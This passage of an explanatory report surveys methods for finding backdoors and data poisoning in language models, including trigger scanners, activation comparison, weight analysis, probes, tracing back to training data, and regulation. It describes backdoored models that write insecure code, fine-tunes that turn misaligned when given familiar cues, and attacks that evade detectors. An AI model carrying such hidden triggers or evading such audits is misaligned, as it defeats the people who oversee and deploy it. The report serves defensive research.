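Even these odds overstate the tester's chance. The largest agent in Hu and colleagues' experiment responded to an everyday trigger only half the time, and at that rate the tester's chance falls to about 5%. The tester must also recognise the result, which can be difficult because deliberately flawed code looks much like careless code. If the trigger is a meaningless string, it may never occur in ordinary text, so ordinary prompts may never reveal it, however many the tester tries.

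Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that a defender has to know which behaviour to look for. Models contain many harmless triggers, and a search for any phrase that changes behaviour would find them too. For example, it would find "Respond Spanish:", which reliably changes a model's language. Other researchers have built methods that assume no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, with some success.

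### Searching for the trigger

Memorisation can help the defender. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft describe a scanner that gets a model to repeat the poisoned examples it learned from. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often write out poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
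2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs, which leaves a manageable list of candidates.
3. It puts each candidate before ordinary questions and looks for three signs: the model makes little use of the candidate when processing the question, it becomes unusually certain of its next tokens, and its answer differs from its normal one.
4. It tries out the ten best candidates to see whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

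The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. The scanner also found a working trigger in five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code.

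The insecure-code test partly supports Hughes and colleagues, because someone had to choose the program that counted security flaws in the last step. The models also had at most 14 billion weights, and all had learned a fixed trigger phrase through fine-tuning. However, the scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase. In the smallest model, one token of a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could prevent this by training the model to ignore near matches to the trigger.

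Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for unusual processing instead of memorised text. They take a clean model and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model. Because these prompts almost certainly lack the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run new prompts through both models and add up the differences over all layers $l$:

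$$s(x) = \sum_l \left\| h_l^{\text{clean}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\|$$

A high score means that the suspect model does something with the prompt that its imitator never learned. Prompts that are only close in meaning to the trigger also score higher. For example, one test model produced a Voldemort quotation whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, and an auditor can get a hint of this behavior from a prompt that makes an ordinary remark about Hogwarts.

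The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model and rated the top ten on a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups come first. Random order scores about 0.01 to 0.02, and their method scored between 0.30 and 0.80 on eight backdoored models. The method still worked when an attacker trained the suspect model to stay close to the clean model, because this training also weakened the backdoor. But the researchers had included a few groups related to the triggers, which they expected any large collection to contain. The ranking would not point an auditor toward the trigger if none of the auditor's prompts were related to it.

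A defender who knows which bad behaviour to look for but has no clean model can search for the trigger by testing words one at a time. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion weights to test such methods. They added each of about 24,000 words and word pieces separately to test prompts, then ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

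However, they had put the trigger on the list themselves. The result shows that an effective trigger often stands out once someone tries it. Testing every token in the vocabulary would cover any single-token trigger, but there are far too many possible phrases to test. Automated phrase searches never found the planted trigger and found general jailbreaks instead. Some poisoned models had become so easy to jailbreak that the trigger no longer stood out. In one, 97% of random candidates had the desired effect. Hughes and colleagues point out that such weakness is itself a warning sign, though a skilled attacker would avoid causing it.

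Realistic triggers are also harder to find from the model's internals. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use the activations behind the bad behaviour to reconstruct triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading the weights without running the model

Running a suspect model can be risky if it has access to tools, and it requires guessing what to type. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of its trusted base model. For each token $v$ in the vocabulary, the method computes how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token, $s_v$. This number is of little use alone, because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes give similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures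 how unusual it is compared with several clean fine-tunes of the same base model:

$$z_v = \frac{s_v - \mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

Here $\mu_v$ and $\sigma_v$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score in the clean models. In one model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" had the highest $z_v$ of all 49,152 tokens. Across two small models of different designs, the top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

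Khilar then attacked the method. An attacker who knew the formula and trained the model to keep this score low escaped detection every time, and the backdoor still worked on every test prompt. Another attack, which left a larger block of early layers untrained and filled it with noise or other harmless-looking changes, reduced the method's successes to 0 of 16. Khilar also cites the conclusion of TrojAI, a US government research programme, that weight analysis works best on smaller models when there are clean models for comparison, and gets much worse on large, complex ones.

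Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, a person who constructs the weights can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Khilar also cites Kaneko's argument that a trigger planted through data must be learnable, since training has to learn it, so an analyst with the weights could reconstruct it too. If this is right, a backdoor could be much harder to find in a checkpoint whose weights someone altered directly than in a model whose training data an outsider poisoned.

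### Probes and steering

A probe on a model's activations can detect a backdoor when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments on deliberately backdoored models in which probes reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. The researchers could build the probes from general pairs of statements, without knowing the trigger.

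Such a probe can monitor a model in use, but it can't clear a model before release, because it has nothing to detect until someone supplies the trigger. The probe's direction also may not switch the backdoor off, since a probe can evidently detect a sign of the behaviour without identifying its cause. In November 2026 Harabor and colleagues steered 16 backdoored models, with up to 8 billion weights, along a direction from the six questions in Anthropic's original work on these probes. This switched off the backdoors no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a defender who had the trigger would hardly need it.

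### Misalignment that appears only in familiar contexts

A model can acquire a trigger even when no attacker has planted one. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and good conversations. They asked the models standard open-ended questions about wishes, money and ruling the world. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, at most about 2% of the answers were misaligned. When they told the models to write their answers as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

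The cue can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

These results suggest that some remedies for emergent misalignment work less well than they appeared to. Earlier researchers had found that training on insecure code caused little misalignment if the user in the data requested the code for a security course. GPT-4.1 trained on this data passed the general test, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class. For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%. Inoculation left similar gaps, and sometimes even an instruction with the opposite meaning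 triggered the bad behaviour. Further training on 10,000 good conversations worked much better, reducing GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers with the Python instruction to 0.41%, though the original model's rate was zero.

A developer should therefore write test prompts that resemble each part of the training data in format, subject and instructions. This is practical for a fine-tuning set of known origin. A company without access to the data can only vary the prompts widely and include the ones its own application uses.

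### Testing the data

Provenance records show where each document came from and when the developer collected it. They can include a hash, a short code computed from the text that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the text. If a dataset is a list of web addresses, its maker can publish a hash for each page so that anyone who downloads the page later can check that it hasn't changed. This check defeats an attacker who buys an expired domain and changes its pages. It doesn't help if a page was already poisoned when the maker listed it, and it also rejects pages where only an advertisement has changed.

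Checking the content is harder, because harmful training data can look harmless. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 27 billion weights on wrong answers to mathematics problems. As the answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. They also trained the model on false accounts of 12 recent news events, for example accounts that changed the outcome. For 11 of the 12, the fine-tuned model became more misaligned when the examples came from a model simply told to assert the falsehood than when they described a coherent world in which it was true.

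A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and a language model asked to judge harm flagged at most 1.2%. The same two filters caught 76% to 99% of openly bad medical and financial advice. Persona vectors, directions for character traits much like persona features, responded to the false data. But that result came from comparing each dataset with a true version of the same text, which a developer won't usually have, and the vectors didn't show which falsehoods would do more damage. Testing each dataset by training a small model on it can also miss a poison, because clean data can strengthen one that had no effect alone.

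If a model has already misbehaved, its developer can try to trace the behaviour back to documents. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey the methods. OLMoTrace searches the training data for long passages that match a model's output word for word, which suits memorised text. Other methods estimate how much a document contributed to a behaviour that it doesn't state. One training step on document $d$, with step size $\eta$, changes the loss on an example of the behaviour, $b$, by approximately

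$$\Delta L(b) \approx -\eta\; \nabla L(b) \cdot \nabla L(d)$$

Each $\nabla L$ lists how the loss would change with each weight. If the two lists point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and training on the document made the behaviour more likely. For example, with two weights, if $\nabla L(b) = (2, 1)$ and $\nabla L(d) = (3, -1)$, the product is $2 \times 3 + 1 \times (-1) = 5$, so the document made the behaviour more likely. Doing this for billions of weights and documents takes a lot of computation, so researchers use approximations.

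*GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, says that simple methods, such as asking a language model to read the documents, can work well when the behaviour is obvious in them. Tracing a behaviour to its source in the data is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread over the whole dataset. In a controlled test with poisoned and clean datasets, the paper's gradient-based method identified a planted trait without advance knowledge of it.

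### What officials ask for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document where their training data came from and how they selected it, and to publish a summary of the data. These duties began in August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027. Under the official summary template, larger companies list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. This list might reveal that a model was trained on a large forum, but not that its training data included 250 poisoned pages from obscure sites.

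The Act also requires evaluations, including adversarial testing, for the most capable models. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies it lists fine-tuning as one way to bring out a model's abilities. Under the code, evaluators should match what a realistic attacker could do, so a refusal count alone would not be enough. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet, mention data poisoning.

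*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends tracking provenance, checking hashes and signing approved versions of a dataset. It also recommends that companies using someone else's model be able to get a certificate that its training data contained no known compromised data. The word "known" makes the certificate much weaker, because a developer who never checked the data could honestly sign it. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) takes a more realistic approach to detection. It asks developers to record the address of each page they scrape and the time they scraped it, so that they can check their data when someone later reports a poisoning attack.

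### What a company can learn about a model it did not train

A company's options depend on what its supplier provides. Each row of the table adds to the access in the row above.

| Access | Tests this makes possible | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| API only | Refusals, security of generated code, decisions on applicants who differ only in name or dialect | Suppressed knowledge and rare triggers |
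| Weights | Fine-tuning, trigger scanners, probes | Triggers of a type that the scanners don't cover |
| Trusted base model | Comparison of weights and activations | Anything already in the base model |
| Training data | Searches, tracing, prompts that resemble the data | Subtle signals spread over many documents |

Most companies that buy a coding assistant are in the first row. They can test it on the kinds of tasks and files they work with, and scan the code it writes for flaws. They can also ask the supplier which tests it ran and whether these included fine-tuning. If a trigger scanner finds nothing, a backdoor is less likely but still possible. Microsoft recommends combining such tests with a secure build process and monitoring in production. A supplier can replace the model behind an API, so the company has to repeat its tests with every new version.
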